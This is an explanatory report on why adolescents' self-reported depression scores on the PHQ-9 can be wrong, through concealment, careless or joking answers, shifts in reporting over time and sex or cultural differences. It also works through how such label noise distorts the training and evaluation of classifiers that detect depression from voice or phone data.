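For adolescents, a parent's report is the nearest thing to an outside check. In a study run by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) at a large American pediatric network, adolescents aged 11 to 17 (CHOP) and their parents separately answered computerized questions about whether the adolescent had ever thought about suicide. When parents said their child had thought about suicide, 48.4% of the adolescents denied it. When parents reported frequent thoughts of death, 67.5% denied them (Psychiatric News, 2019).

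The 48.4% figure can't be read as a rate of concealment, because a parent can misinterpret a dramatic remark and an adolescent can forget a passing thought from years ago. Parents are also a poor standard, since half of them were unaware of suicidal thoughts that their children did report. Still, a parent has little reason to invent a child's suicidal thoughts, so some of the denials were presumably false.

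Researchers can also use a *list experiment*, which *Can you repeat the question?* explains and which needs no records. Half of the participants see a list of harmless experiences and say how many apply to them, but not which ones. The other half see the same list with the sensitive item added. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.7, about 20% of people have had the sensitive experience, and nobody has had to admit to it.

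Evidence that list experiments improve accuracy is mixed, and none on depression seem to have been published. The method is also imprecise. With 1,000 participants and answers that typically vary by about one item, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. Because individual answers don't show who has the experience, a list experiment can estimate how much a questionnaire misses but can't supply labels for training a model.

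### Why pupils' intentions and the trials disagree

In the Birmingham survey by Palmer and colleagues, up to 12.6% of secondary pupils said they would answer less honestly if particular people could see their answers under their names. In the OxWell survey, 13% said privacy worries had already affected the accuracy of their answers. However, the trials in Lima and Rotterdam found almost no under-reporting.

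The Swedish result could be explained by participants not reading the consent forms. Andersson and colleagues cite evidence that people often agree to forms without reading them, and their three groups differed only in a few lines of text. But pupils in Lima had to write their own names, and nurses in Rotterdam explained the rules aloud, so unread forms can't explain the results of the classroom trials.

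A weak contrast between the groups better explains those results. In Rotterdam, the named pupils got a sealed envelope and a firm promise, while some pupils in the anonymous classes doubted that the survey was really anonymous. In Lima, the instructions linked the name to collecting the forms and did not suggest that anyone would act on a high score. Neither classroom trial tested the situation Palmer's pupils had imagined, in which school staff, parents or an outside professional would read what they wrote.

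Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a model of why a promise of anonymity might not help much. Suppose a person thinks that exposure would cost them *c* and that lying costs them *d*, in discomfort. They hide the illness if

*c* × π > *d*

where π is the chance they assign to exposure. The key assumption is that people don't estimate π for each situation, because they can't. They use an average over all the occasions when somebody asks about their health. If *c* is 10, *d* is 1 and the average π is 20%, the expected cost of honesty is 2, so the person lies. The true chance of exposure in an anonymous survey might be 1%, which would make the expected cost 0.1 and honesty the better choice, but the person never makes that calculation.

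If adolescents reason like this, many could hide symptoms in both groups of a trial, and the trial would find no difference. The Birmingham survey is evidence against the strong version of the model, because pupils who ignored the particular situation would not say that their answers depended on who was reading. But some adolescents may discount promises while others rely on them.

Some of the conflict probably also arises because people don't always do what they say they would, but no study asked pupils what they would do and then checked whether they did it. The closest evidence is the 5.9 percentage point drop in consent in Sweden. In Birmingham, around 7% of secondary pupils said that identification would make them less likely to take part. The groups are too different for the similarity to mean much, but it is consistent with some people declining to take part when they lose privacy.

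The trials were also too small, and they mostly compared averages, which change little when only a few people answer differently. In the earlier example of a school with 1,000 pupils, 53 tone down their answers enough to fall below the cut-off, which lowers the label's sensitivity from 90% to 63%. If each of them takes 5 points off their score, the school's average falls by only 0.27 points.

If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6, a trial would need about 8,000 pupils per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Comparing the share of positive labels, which falls from 35.1% to 29.8%, would require fewer pupils, but still about 1,200 per group. The Rotterdam trial had about 350 per group and the Lima trial fewer than 100. Trials that assign whole classes would need more pupils than either estimate.

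So the label could lose more than a quarter of its sensitivity with almost no visible effect on the results of these trials. The trials rule out that most adolescents change their answers a lot when they write down their names. They provide very little evidence about a minority who do, and in Birmingham the most guarded pupils were those with low well-being.

Under-reporting may also differ between symptoms. In *Disclosing depressive symptoms*, Kristófersdóttir, Vésteinsdóttir and Kristjánsdóttir asked a general population sample how sensitive the PHQ-9 items were. The answers followed a known division between emotional and physical symptoms. A girl might therefore deny feeling worthless but still admit to poor sleep and tiredness. Whether her label changes depends on how many points her physical symptoms contribute. Maya, the fictional 15-year-old, would drop from 11 to 7 points if she denied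 her low mood, loss of interest and bad feelings about herself.

### The size of effect that remains plausible

The evidence is consistent with either no effect or a modest drop in reported problems when a form asks for names with a believable promise of confidentiality. In Rotterdam, names could have lowered reported problems by up to about a seventh of a standard deviation, given the margin of error. This limit ignores the effects of classes and the mismatch between the groups. If every pupil's score fell by that much, the share above the cut-off in a school would drop from 35% to about 30%. In Sweden, combining the two confidential groups gives a drop of 5 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost 0 to 10.

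The harm to the labels depends on which pupils drop out of the positive group. In the school of 1,000, a 5-point fall in the share of positives means 50 fewer positive labels. If depressed and non-depressed pupils in that group were equally likely to drop below the cut-off, about 13 of the 50 would be depressed, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 77%. If all 50 were depressed, it would fall to 40%. If none were, the labels would improve. The share of positives is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

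Spoken questions probably lower the number of positive results much more. In Zimbabwe, the rate with an interviewer was about a fifth lower than on paper and a third lower than on the computer. In the Pennsylvania clinic, the spoken rate was more than two-thirds lower than the written one, though that comparison wasn't randomized and the wording differed. We have no good estimate of how much adolescents under-report on a form that a parent or teacher will read. The results from soldiers and from the consent form on suicidal thoughts suggest that the effect could be larger than any in the classroom trials.

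No study seems to have varied anonymity, mode or disguise and then given the same adolescents a diagnostic interview. Without such interviews, it is hard to tell whether higher scores in more private conditions partly reflect careless answers or exaggeration, which anonymity may also encourage.

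## What else distorts the answers besides concealment?

Adolescents with nothing to hide can also get the wrong label. Some tick boxes without reading the questions, and some give absurd answers for fun. Others answer sincerely but may understand "down" or "hopeless" differently from adolescents ten years earlier, of the other sex, or in another country.

### Careless and joking answers

*Straight-line* answering means ticking the same column for every question. It has turned up even in an AI company's data. If a bored pupil does this on the PHQ-9, the label depends only on which column they picked.

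| How the pupil fills in the PHQ-9 | Total | Label at a cut-off of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "Not at all" throughout | 0 | Negative |
| "Several days" throughout | 9 | Negative |
| "More than half the days" throughout | 18 | Positive |
| "Nearly every day" throughout | 27 | Positive |
| At random | 13.5 on average | Positive about 88% of the time |

The last row assumes the pupil is equally likely to tick each box. Each item adds 1.5 points on average and the total has a standard deviation of about 3.4, so most totals are above the cut-off. In Nepal, 90% of the adolescents with depression scored 11 or more. A form filled in at random is therefore about as likely to produce a positive label as a form from a depressed adolescent.

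Some questionnaires word a few statements in the opposite direction, so a pupil who agrees with everything gives contradictory answers. All nine PHQ-9 items describe problems, so a bored pupil who marks every item zero gives the same answers as one with no symptoms.

Answering quickly may be another sign of carelessness. In *Investigating the Reliability of Self-report Data in the Wild*, Gao, Rahaman and colleagues (2021) asked 23 students aged 15 to 17 to answer five questions about their engagement in class, up to three times a day for four weeks. The students also rated their confidence in their answers. Those who took longer tended to be more confident, and two of the fastest were among the least confident. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the confidence question was optional and preset to "moderately confident", so a student in a hurry could have left it unchanged.

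Joking answers are rarer but can distort the results more, because jokers tend to choose extreme answers. *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders* (Robinson-Cimpian, 2014) studies young people who give extreme and possibly untrue answers to many questions. The idea came from a reviewer of an earlier study, who asked how the researchers could know that the teenagers who said they were gay really were. To identify likely jokers, Robinson-Cimpian looked for rare answers unrelated to sexual orientation that a prankster might find funny, such as being exceptionally tall or having two or more children.

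He then applied ten such questions to a survey of more than 11,800 students at 22 Wisconsin high schools, according to the University of Illinois' *Analytic method uncovers pranksters who tamper with surveys*. More than 95% of the students gave fewer than two of the rare answers, and about 2% gave three or more. That second share was 11.7% among students who said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning, and 1.5% among those who said they were heterosexual.

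Removing the 2% lowered the share of transgender students who reported frequent suicidal thoughts from more than 25% to below 1%. Among their peers, the share before the removal was 1.2%. The gap in frequent suicidal thoughts between heterosexual students and sexual minorities shrank by more than two-thirds, and the gap between students with and without disabilities by more than 80%.

False answers distort results most for small groups. Suppose a survey covers 10,000 pupils, of whom 100 belong to a minority, and 5% of pupils in every group often think about suicide. If 50 pupils outside the minority who have no such thoughts claim both to belong to it and to think about suicide often, and everyone else answers truthfully, the survey will put the minority's rate at 37% (55 of 150) and everyone else's at about 5%.

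| | True number | Number in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Minority pupils | 100 | 150 |
| Minority pupils with frequent suicidal thoughts | 5 (5%) | 55 (37%) |
| All pupils with frequent suicidal thoughts | 500 (5%) | 550 (5.5%) |

Fifty jokers barely change the rate for the whole survey, but they make the minority's rate more than seven times too high.

Robinson-Cimpian's filter probably also removes some honest pupils, because a few teenagers really are very tall and some really do have children. The corrected result for transgender students, which puts them level with their peers, may therefore be too low. KFF still reports more suicidality among LGBTQ youth than among their peers, although pupils who answered as a joke may have inflated those figures too. In the Wisconsin data, part of the gap for sexual minorities remained after filtering.

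Joke answers distort depression labels more when the positive class is small. In *Depressive Symptomatology among Norwegian Adolescent Boys and Girls*, a study of 846 pupils, 17.1% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 but only 2.4% scored 20 or more. If 1% of pupils had ticked "nearly every day" for every item as a joke, they would make up 6% of the positive labels at a cut-off of 10, but 42% of the "severe" band. A model trained to find severe cases, or to predict the item on suicidal thoughts, would therefore have a larger share of jokes among its positive examples than a model trained on the usual label.

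Deleting suspicious answers can itself distort the results, because a pupil who refuses to answer isn't necessarily careless. Norwegian girls who said they didn't know, or wouldn't say, whether they had ever harmed themselves scored 5.8 points higher on the PHQ-9 than girls who said no, while girls who said yes scored 5.6 points higher. A cleaning rule that treated non-answers as a sign of carelessness would have removed some of the most distressed girls in the sample.

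### Changes in reporting from year to year

Surveys of American teenagers consistently show that depression rose for years and then began to fall. In the CDC's high school survey, the YRBS, the share of girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, and the share of boys from 21% to 29%, according to Science News' *Boys experience depression differently than girls. Here's why that matters*. JED's *New CDC Report Offers Glimpse at Trends in Youth Mental Health* (2024) puts the 2023 shares at 53% and 28%. In the CDC's 2025 results, persistent sadness had fallen further, though not back to its 2015 level, and fewer students than in 2023 had seriously considered suicide, made a plan or attempted it.

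The federal NSDUH survey shows a steeper decline. RAND's *Adolescent Depression Trend Reversed as Share Receiving Treatment Increased* (2026) describes an analysis of 45,618 adolescents by RAND's Joshua Breslau and others. Major depressive episodes fell by more than a quarter from 2021 to 2024, with declines among both boys and girls. Psychiatric News' *Prevalence of Major Depression in Teens Drops From Pandemic-Era High* (2026) gives the figures by age.

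| Age | 2021 | 2024 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 13.8% | 8.8% | 36% |
| 14–15 | 20.6% | 15.5% | 25% |
| 16–17 | 27.2% | 19.3% | 29% |

The decline seems to have slowed or stopped since then, because the figure for all 12- to 17-year-olds was about 15% in both 2024 and 2025.

Since 2021, people have answered the NSDUH either in person or online, according to SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026). SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* tells researchers not to combine the new data with data from 2020 or earlier, so this series can't be extended backwards. The survey recorded a near doubling of major depression before the pandemic, but the size of any jump between 2020 and 2021 is unknown because the method changed at the same time.

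Changing even a few words in a question can shift the answers enough that they can't be compared across years. Until 2023, NSDUH asked about using inhalants "for kicks or to get high". In 2024 the wording became "for fun or to get high", and in 2025 just "to get high". The 2025 answers differed so much from earlier ones that SAMHSA no longer compares them.

The YRBS has kept its question on sadness, but fewer schools and students take part. *Overview and Methods for the Youth Risk Behavior Surveillance System* reports an overall response rate of 57.5% for 2021, after a steady decline since 2011. CDC's statisticians found signs that participating schools differed from those that did not take part, although they think weighting the data largely corrected for this.

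### Are adolescents more depressed, or more willing to say so?

In *Are Mental Health Awareness Efforts Contributing to the Rise in Reported Mental Health Problems?* (2023), psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews suggest that awareness campaigns raise reported rates in two ways, which they call the *prevalence inflation hypothesis*. Some adolescents recognize symptoms they would previously have overlooked, which makes their answers more accurate. Others start to interpret ordinary distress as a disorder. Foulkes and Andrews argue that this second group may then see themselves as ill and avoid things that make them anxious, which can produce real symptoms.

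Both effects add positive answers, but better recognition raises sensitivity while overinterpretation lowers specificity. Because most adolescents are not depressed, a small amount of overinterpretation can cancel out the benefit. In the school of 1,000 with 100 depressed pupils, at the accuracy found in Nepal, 90 depressed pupils and 261 others get a positive label. If awareness leads half of the ten missed pupils to report their symptoms, and one in twenty of the 639 correctly negative pupils to report ordinary distress as symptoms, there are 5 more correct positives and 32 more false ones.

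The evidence for the hypothesis is mostly indirect. In an Australian trial of a school program that taught emotional skills to whole classes, pupils reported more depression and anxiety just after the program than pupils who had ordinary lessons (Harvey and colleagues, 2023). That fits the idea that dwelling on emotions can increase reported symptoms, but the trial couldn't show whether the pupils felt worse or only described themselves differently. In the YRBS, more students reported persistent sadness over the ten years to 2025, but fewer reported an injury from a suicide attempt. If serious depression had grown as fast as reported sadness, injuries would probably have risen too, unless better treatment prevented them.

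Suicide deaths are harder to explain as a change in reporting, because they don't depend on what teenagers say about their feelings. Science News reports provisional figures showing that the suicide rate among 15- to 24-year-olds rose by 5% for females and 8% for males from 2020 to 2021. These figures cover only one year, and they show a larger rise among males, whereas answers to the sadness question worsened more among girls. Suicide is also rare and has several causes besides depression, including access to guns.

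The numbers fell by a quarter in the three years after 2021, which counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which growing awareness keeps pushing them up. Episodes with severe impairment also declined about as much as episodes overall. If teenagers had only stopped relabeling mild distress, mild cases should have fallen most. However, adolescents judge their own impairment, so a general change in how they describe themselves could lower both figures. At least part of the decline is probably real, because it appears in two surveys with different questions and settings, but neither survey checked its results with clinical interviews.

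Official records can also change for reasons unrelated to adolescents' health. In *To What Extent Are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?* (2024), the economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie attribute much of the rise in recorded suicide-related hospital visits in New Jersey to changes in screening and coding. Federal guidelines began recommending yearly depression screening for teenage girls in 2011, and a few years later new coding rules changed how hospitals recorded self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

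Their result has little bearing on the YRBS, since hospital coding can't affect what a student ticks in a classroom. It matters for teams that take clinical labels from health records, where the same suicidal thoughts could have given a girl a negative label in 2009 and a positive one in 2017.

### A model trained on earlier years

Suppose a team trained a model on adolescents' voices in 2021, when 21% had a positive label, and used it in 2024, when 15% did. If fewer adolescents really were depressed, and depressed voices sounded the same in both years, the model's probabilities would be too high. The team could correct them by multiplying the odds by

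(0.15 / 0.85) / (0.21 / 0.79) = 0.66

An adolescent to whom the model gave a 50% probability would then get about 40%. The ranking of adolescents would not change.

If just as many adolescents were depressed in 2024 as in 2021 but they were less inclined to say so, the original 50% would still be right. Cutting it to 40% would match the new labels better but be less accurate about the adolescent's condition, and some depressed teenagers would fall below the team's threshold for offering help. If instead teenagers in 2021 were unusually ready to call ordinary stress depression, the model learned to flag ordinary stress, and the correction would remove only some of those false alarms.

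The labels look the same in all of these cases, so to tell them apart, a team would need clinical interviews with a sample of adolescents, done the same way in both years. SAMHSA did follow-up interviews like these in 2023 and 2024 to update its mental illness estimates, but only with adults.

Combining data from before and after a change in how it was collected creates another problem. If older recordings came from interviewers' laptops and newer ones from teenagers' phones, and the newer respondents also reported more symptoms because they answered in private, a model could learn to associate phone audio with depression. It would score well on held-out participants from the same pool but fail once everyone used a phone.

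### Do boys and girls mean the same thing by a score?

Two adolescents who are equally depressed should, on average, get equal scores. *Measurement invariance* is the technical name for this property, and researchers test for it with a model of how people answer each item:

answer to item *j* = *τⱼ* + *λⱼ* × severity + error

Here *λⱼ*, the item's *loading*, is how much the answer rises as depression gets worse, and *τⱼ*, its *intercept*, is the answer expected from someone at the zero point of the severity scale. Invariance has three levels. *Configural* invariance means the same items measure the same thing in both groups, *metric* invariance adds equal loadings, and *scalar* invariance adds equal intercepts. Researchers can fairly compare average scores between groups only if scalar invariance holds.

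Suppose boys score on average 0.3 points lower than equally depressed girls on each of four of the nine items. A girl with an expected score of 10.6 gets a positive label, while an equally depressed boy has an expected score of 9.4 and gets a negative one.

The Norwegian study tested this with 387 boys and 459 girls. Girls averaged 6.9 on the PHQ-9 and boys 4.6, and 23.8% of girls scored 10 or more, compared with 9.3% of boys. The items formed a single scale in both groups, but the researchers rejected both metric invariance (equal loadings) and scalar invariance (equal intercepts). The evidence against equal loadings was mixed, because the main statistical test found no significant difference and only some measures of fit got worse. The evidence against equal intercepts was much stronger (p < 0.001).

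The pattern of answers shows which items are distorted. If girls scored higher only because they were more depressed than boys, the gap between them on each item should be roughly proportional to how strongly that item tracks the whole scale. The last column below is a rough calculation on that basis from the study's published averages and loadings.

| Item | Boys | Girls | Actual gap | Expected gap |
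|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling down, irritable or hopeless | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Feeling bad about oneself | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Trouble sleeping | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Tiredness | 0.87 | 1.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Trouble concentrating | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Moving slowly or being restless | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The gap between girls and boys is much larger than expected on low mood and almost absent on slowness and restlessness. Either boys underreport low mood, or girls with the same level of depression feel or report more sadness, but the statistics can't show which.

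They also can't detect a bias that affects every item in proportion to its loading. If boys understated all their symptoms in that way, their answers would look like those of a group with less depression. So the studies that did find the PHQ-9 invariant by sex, two of which the Norwegian researchers cite, show that boys and girls use the items in the same relative way, but not that a boy and a girl with the same score are equally ill. Checking that requires an outside standard such as a diagnostic interview. In the Nepal study, boys' positive labels were right less often than girls', but there were too few depressed boys to settle the question.

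A model can pick up the difference even if its inputs don't include sex. Older boys have lower voices, so a model trained on recordings may learn to associate a low pitch with a lower chance of a positive label, whether the boys are well or just mark lower numbers on the questionnaire.

### Irritability in boys

Some psychologists think standard questions miss depressed boys because boys are more likely to get angry, drink or take risks than to report sadness. The Male Depression Risk Scale, developed by the Australian psychologist Simon Rice, asks about such behavior and leaves out sadness. In a study reported by Science News, Rice's team gave 1,000 Canadian men both this scale and a traditional one. Of these men, 12% scored as depressed on both scales, 8% only on the traditional scale, and 11% only on the men's scale.

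The claim that ordinary questionnaires miss about one in ten males comes from that 11%, but it assumes the men's scale was right whenever the two questionnaires disagreed. The kappa for their agreement works out to about 0.44. A man who drinks heavily and loses his temper may have an alcohol problem without depression. The men were also adults. Even if the same 11 percentage points applied to teenage boys, and the YRBS missed no depressed girls, the boys' 2021 figure would rise from 29% to 40%, still well below the girls' 57%.

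Kathleen Ethier, who headed the CDC division that runs the YRBS, told Science News that the survey's question predicts depressive symptoms well in both sexes. She sees boys' bad behavior in class as part of a wider mental health crisis rather than as depression. Ryon McDermott, a psychologist who studies how to measure depression, thinks many boys who act out are depressed, though others may have ADHD. He also says a depressed man would on average score lower than an equally depressed woman on a scale built around sadness, which is a failure of scalar invariance.

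Clinicians may miss the same boys. In 1983, health officials on the Swedish island of Gotland trained doctors to treat depression. Suicides among women fell from 11 in the two and a half years before the program to 2 in the two and a half years after it, while those among men went from 16 to 15. Wolfgang Rutz, a psychiatrist there, suspected that doctors overlooked men whose depression showed as hostility. The numbers are small, and men were also less likely to seek help, but the example suggests that clinical labels may not correct the bias in a questionnaire.

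Researchers interviewed by Science News hoped that adding the word "irritable" to survey questions would identify many more depressed boys. The Norwegian results are discouraging because the first PHQ-A item already includes the word and had the largest gap between girls and boys, though the gap might have been even larger without it. Irritability also isn't specific to boys. *The hidden burden*, a study of 12- to 17-year-olds from a 2017 national survey in England, links girls' self-reported irritability to a higher psychiatric risk. Its researchers suggest that irritable girls have received too little attention partly because clinics see more irritable boys. A question on irritability could therefore identify more depressed girls as well.

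### Bodily symptoms across cultures

People in some countries are more likely to describe depression as tiredness, pain or poor sleep than as sadness. The PHQ-9 has items for tiredness and sleep but none for pain, so headaches and stomach pains add nothing to the score. An adolescent who marks sleep, appetite and tiredness "nearly every day" and everything else "not at all" scores 9 and gets a negative label.

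The best-known comparison, *An International Study of the Relation between Somatic Symptoms and Depression* (Simon, VonKorff and colleagues, 1999), covered 1,146 adults with major depression at primary care centers in 14 countries. Of these patients, 69% had mentioned only bodily symptoms to explain their visit, ranging from 45% to 95% across centers. But when researchers asked directly about psychological symptoms, only 11% denied having any, and that share did not differ significantly between centers. Much of the difference between centers was in what patients chose to bring up, and those with no regular doctor were more likely to mention only bodily symptoms.

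Questionnaires ask about symptoms directly, so their labels may carry over between cultures better than differences in how people talk about depression would suggest. A model's inputs may not carry over as well, so a detector trained on the speech of American teenagers could miss depressed teenagers elsewhere who talk about headaches, even if the PHQ-9 labels were equally accurate in both places.

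Physical illness can cause the opposite error by adding points for tiredness or poor sleep. In Norway, about a fifth of pupils reported a diagnosed chronic illness. Boys with one scored 1.5 points higher than other boys, and girls with one scored 1.0 points higher than other girls, though the difference among girls could be due to chance. Chronic illness can also make teenagers depressed, so some of those extra points probably reflected real depression.

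The same study found almost no difference in scores between pupils with and without an immigrant background. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because scores could also be similar if one group had more depression but reported it less. Differences in what a score means could also partly explain why the best cut-off varied from 8 in Mozambique to 11 in the United States.

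## What happens to a classifier trained and tested on wrong labels?

Concealment, careless answers and misread questions all produce labels that don't match the adolescents' real condition. Machine learning researchers call this *label noise*. If the errors are random, a model can still learn to rank adolescents correctly, but its probabilities will be wrong and its test results will look worse than they should. If the errors are correlated with something in the model's inputs, the model learns the errors too, and its test results can look better than they should.

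### A school with 105 positive labels

Suppose 100 of 1,000 adolescents are depressed, and their labels come from a questionnaire that misses 40% of those who are depressed (*r₁* = 0.4) and wrongly flags 5% of those who are not (*r₀* = 0.05).

| | Positive label | Negative label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not depressed | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

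The rates are invented but plausible. In Maputo, the PHQ-A missed 41% of the depressed pupils at a cut-off of 10. A false-alarm rate of 5% is much lower than the validation studies found, but a much higher rate would be inconsistent with the American surveys from before the pandemic.

Of the 105 adolescents labeled depressed, 45 (43%) are not. False positives and false negatives nearly cancel out in the total, so a survey using these labels would still estimate the rate of depression almost correctly, at 10.5%.

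### What the model learns

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) analyzes the simplest realistic case, in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Every depressed adolescent then has the same 40% chance of a negative label, whether shy or talkative, mildly or severely ill.

Suppose a model can't distinguish between the recordings of 100 adolescents in a very large dataset, and 30 of them are depressed. On average, 18 of the 30 have a positive label, and so do 3.5 of the other 70. The model has to give all 100 the same probability, and the training loss is smallest when that probability equals the share of positive labels. The model therefore learns to predict 21.5%, although 30% of the group is depressed.

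In general, if *p* is the true probability of depression for a given input, the model learns

*q* = (1 − *r₁*) × *p* + *r₀* × (1 − *p*) = *r₀* + (1 − *r₁* − *r₀*) × *p*

In the worked case, *q* = 0.05 + 0.55 × *p*.

| True probability of depression | Probability the model learns | Flagged at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | No |
| 10% | 10.5% | No |
| 30% | 21.5% | No |
| 50% | 32.5% | No |
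| 70% | 43.5% | No |
| 82% | 50% | Only just |
| 100% | 60% | Yes |

The multiplier 1 − *r₁* − *r₀* is Youden's index, and it has to be above zero. If *r₁* and *r₀* added up to 1, depressed adolescents would be as likely as others to get a positive label, so the labels would contain no information about depression.

A threshold of 0.5 on the learned probability corresponds to a much higher threshold on the true one:

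*p* = (0.5 − *r₀*) / (1 − *r₁* − *r₀*) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82

A team that flags everyone with a learned probability above 50% therefore flags only adolescents who are at least 82% likely to be depressed. Few voice recordings give that much certainty, so the model might flag almost nobody. A learned probability of 32.5% corresponds to a true probability of 50%, but the team can't work that out without knowing *r₁* and *r₀*.

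Over-reporting lowers the threshold. If the labels are as accurate as the PHQ-A was in Nepal (*r₁* = 0.10, *r₀* = 0.29), the learned probability ranges from 29% for an adolescent who is certainly well to 90% for one who is certainly depressed. A learned probability of 50% then corresponds to a true probability of only 34%.

### Why the ranking survives

In both cases, *q* rises whenever *p* rises, so ranking adolescents by *q* gives the same order as ranking them by *p*. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) that a model with the highest possible AUC on noisy labels of this sort also has the highest possible AUC on the true ones. The same holds for minimizing the balanced error, which is the average of the model's own missed-case and false-alarm rates. A team can optimize either measure without knowing *r₁*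 or *r₀*.

The noise still makes learning harder, because it shrinks the difference between the groups the model learns from. In the worked case, 57% of the adolescents with a positive label are depressed, and so are 4.5% of those with a negative one. If depressed adolescents paused for 100 milliseconds longer between sentences than others, the two labeled groups would differ by only 53 milliseconds on average. Detecting this smaller difference takes roughly 3.6 times as many recordings, and studies with recordings of adolescents tend to be small.

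### What a perfect detector would score

Testing on the same kind of label is a separate problem, because even a perfect detector would score poorly. Suppose a detector flags all 100 depressed adolescents and nobody else. Only 60 of them have a positive label, so its measured PPV, which machine learning papers usually call *precision*, is 60%. It flagged 60 of the 105 adolescents with positive labels, so its measured sensitivity, or *recall*, is 57%.

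A classifier that detected depression perfectly would have a measured accuracy of 91.5%, only slightly higher than the 89.5% for a program that called everyone healthy.

For an imperfect model that flags a share *s* of depressed adolescents and a share *f* of the others, and whose errors are unrelated to the label's, the measured recall is

[ *s* × (1 − *r₁*) × π + *f* × *r₀* × (1 − π) ] / [ (1 − *r₁*) × π + *r₀* × (1 − π) ]

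where π is the true rate of depression. *s* = 1 and *f* = 0 give the perfect detector's 0.06 / 0.105, or 57%. Medical statisticians know this problem well, and *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives formulas linking a test's apparent accuracy to its true accuracy when the reference standard makes mistakes.

The distortion is worst for rare conditions. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 patients whose labels came from a language model reading radiology reports. When 10% of patients had the disease and the labels had perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity, a flawless diagnostic model appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%, because only 100 of every 190 patients labeled positive had the disease. (The abstract gives the specificity as 95%,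 but the results and this arithmetic support 90%.) When 90% of patients had the disease and the labels missed a tenth of the cases, the model's apparent specificity fell to about 53%.

Chavoshi and colleagues also ran 5,000 trials for each combination of error rates, with a model whose true sensitivity was 95%. At 10% prevalence, whenever the labels' specificity was below 95%, the measured sensitivity was too low in every trial. So repeating a study with the same questionnaire would not correct the result, because each repeat would also underestimate the sensitivity.

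The measured AUC is also lower, because some of the pairs of adolescents used to calculate it include a wrong label.

| Adolescent with a positive label | Adolescent with a negative label | Share of pairs | Chance that the model ranks the first one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | Not depressed | 54.6% | 0.90 |
| Not depressed | Not depressed | 40.9% | 0.50 |
| Depressed | Depressed | 2.6% | 0.50 |
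| Not depressed | Depressed | 1.9% | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 0.71. The 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues gives the general formula,

measured AUC = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true AUC + (*a* + *b*) / 2

where *a* is the share of positive labels that are wrong (45 / 105) and *b* the share of negative labels that are wrong (40 / 895). A perfect detector would score 0.76. With the accuracy found in Nepal and the same 10% rate of depression, it would score only 0.62, because about three-quarters of the positive labels would be wrong.

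If a published model scores 0.85 against labels with a ceiling of 0.76, either the labels are better than assumed or the model is predicting some of their errors along with depression. Even a model that detected depression perfectly could not score above the ceiling by doing that alone.

Sun, Sang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Likelihood-based Nonparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Analysis* that treating an imperfect reference standard as perfect can bias the AUC and other measures based on the ROC curve.

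### Errors that differ between groups

The analysis so far assumes that all depressed adolescents are equally likely to get a negative label, which the evidence on reporting makes unlikely. For example, boys in Norway seem to have marked lower numbers than equally depressed girls on some items.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 adolescents have the same rate of depression. In both groups, the questionnaire wrongly flags 5% of those without depression, but it misses 20% of the depressed adolescents in group A and 50% in group B.

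| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of depression | 10% | 10% |
| Missed-case rate of the label | 20% | 50% |
| Share with a positive label | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Learned probability when the true one is 50% | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| True probability that gives a learned 50% | 60% | 100% |
| Measured recall of a perfect detector | 64% | 53% |
| Measured precision of a perfect detector | 80% | 50% |

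If the model can tell the groups apart, it falsely learns that group B has less depression. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag for help adolescents in group A who are at least 60% likely to be depressed, but in group B only those who are certain to be. Collecting ten times as many questionnaires would leave the labeled rates at 12.5% and 9.5%, so the model would only estimate this false difference more precisely.

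Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove a general version of this limit. Let ε be the share of the population for whom the best guess based on the noisy labels differs from the best guess based on the truth, such as adolescents in the worked case with a true probability between 50% and 82%. In the worst case, a two-class model trained only on the noisy labels has an error rate at least ε/2 higher than the best possible model's, however large the dataset. Zhu and colleagues also show that ordinary training, which ignores the noise, comes close to the best anyone can do with only noisy labels, so a team needs other information to do better.

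Whether the model can tell the groups apart matters a great deal. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, used eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient characteristic such as sex or age. For each, they changed 25% of one group's positive labels to negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them against the original labels. They also measured how well a separate model could identify a patient's group from the image alone. Its AUC ranged from 0.64, for sex in photographs of the retina, to 0.99, for sex in chest X-rays.

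When that AUC was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy, because a model that can't identify the groups has to use one rule for everyone, and the other group's correct labels then outweigh the wrong ones. As the AUC rose above 0.9, the mislabeled group tended to lose more accuracy.

A voice recording reveals the speaker's sex and, to some extent, age, while a record of phone unlocks may reveal much less. The same biased questionnaire could therefore harm a voice model more than a phone-use model. Leaving sex out of the inputs helps little if the voice reveals it anyway.

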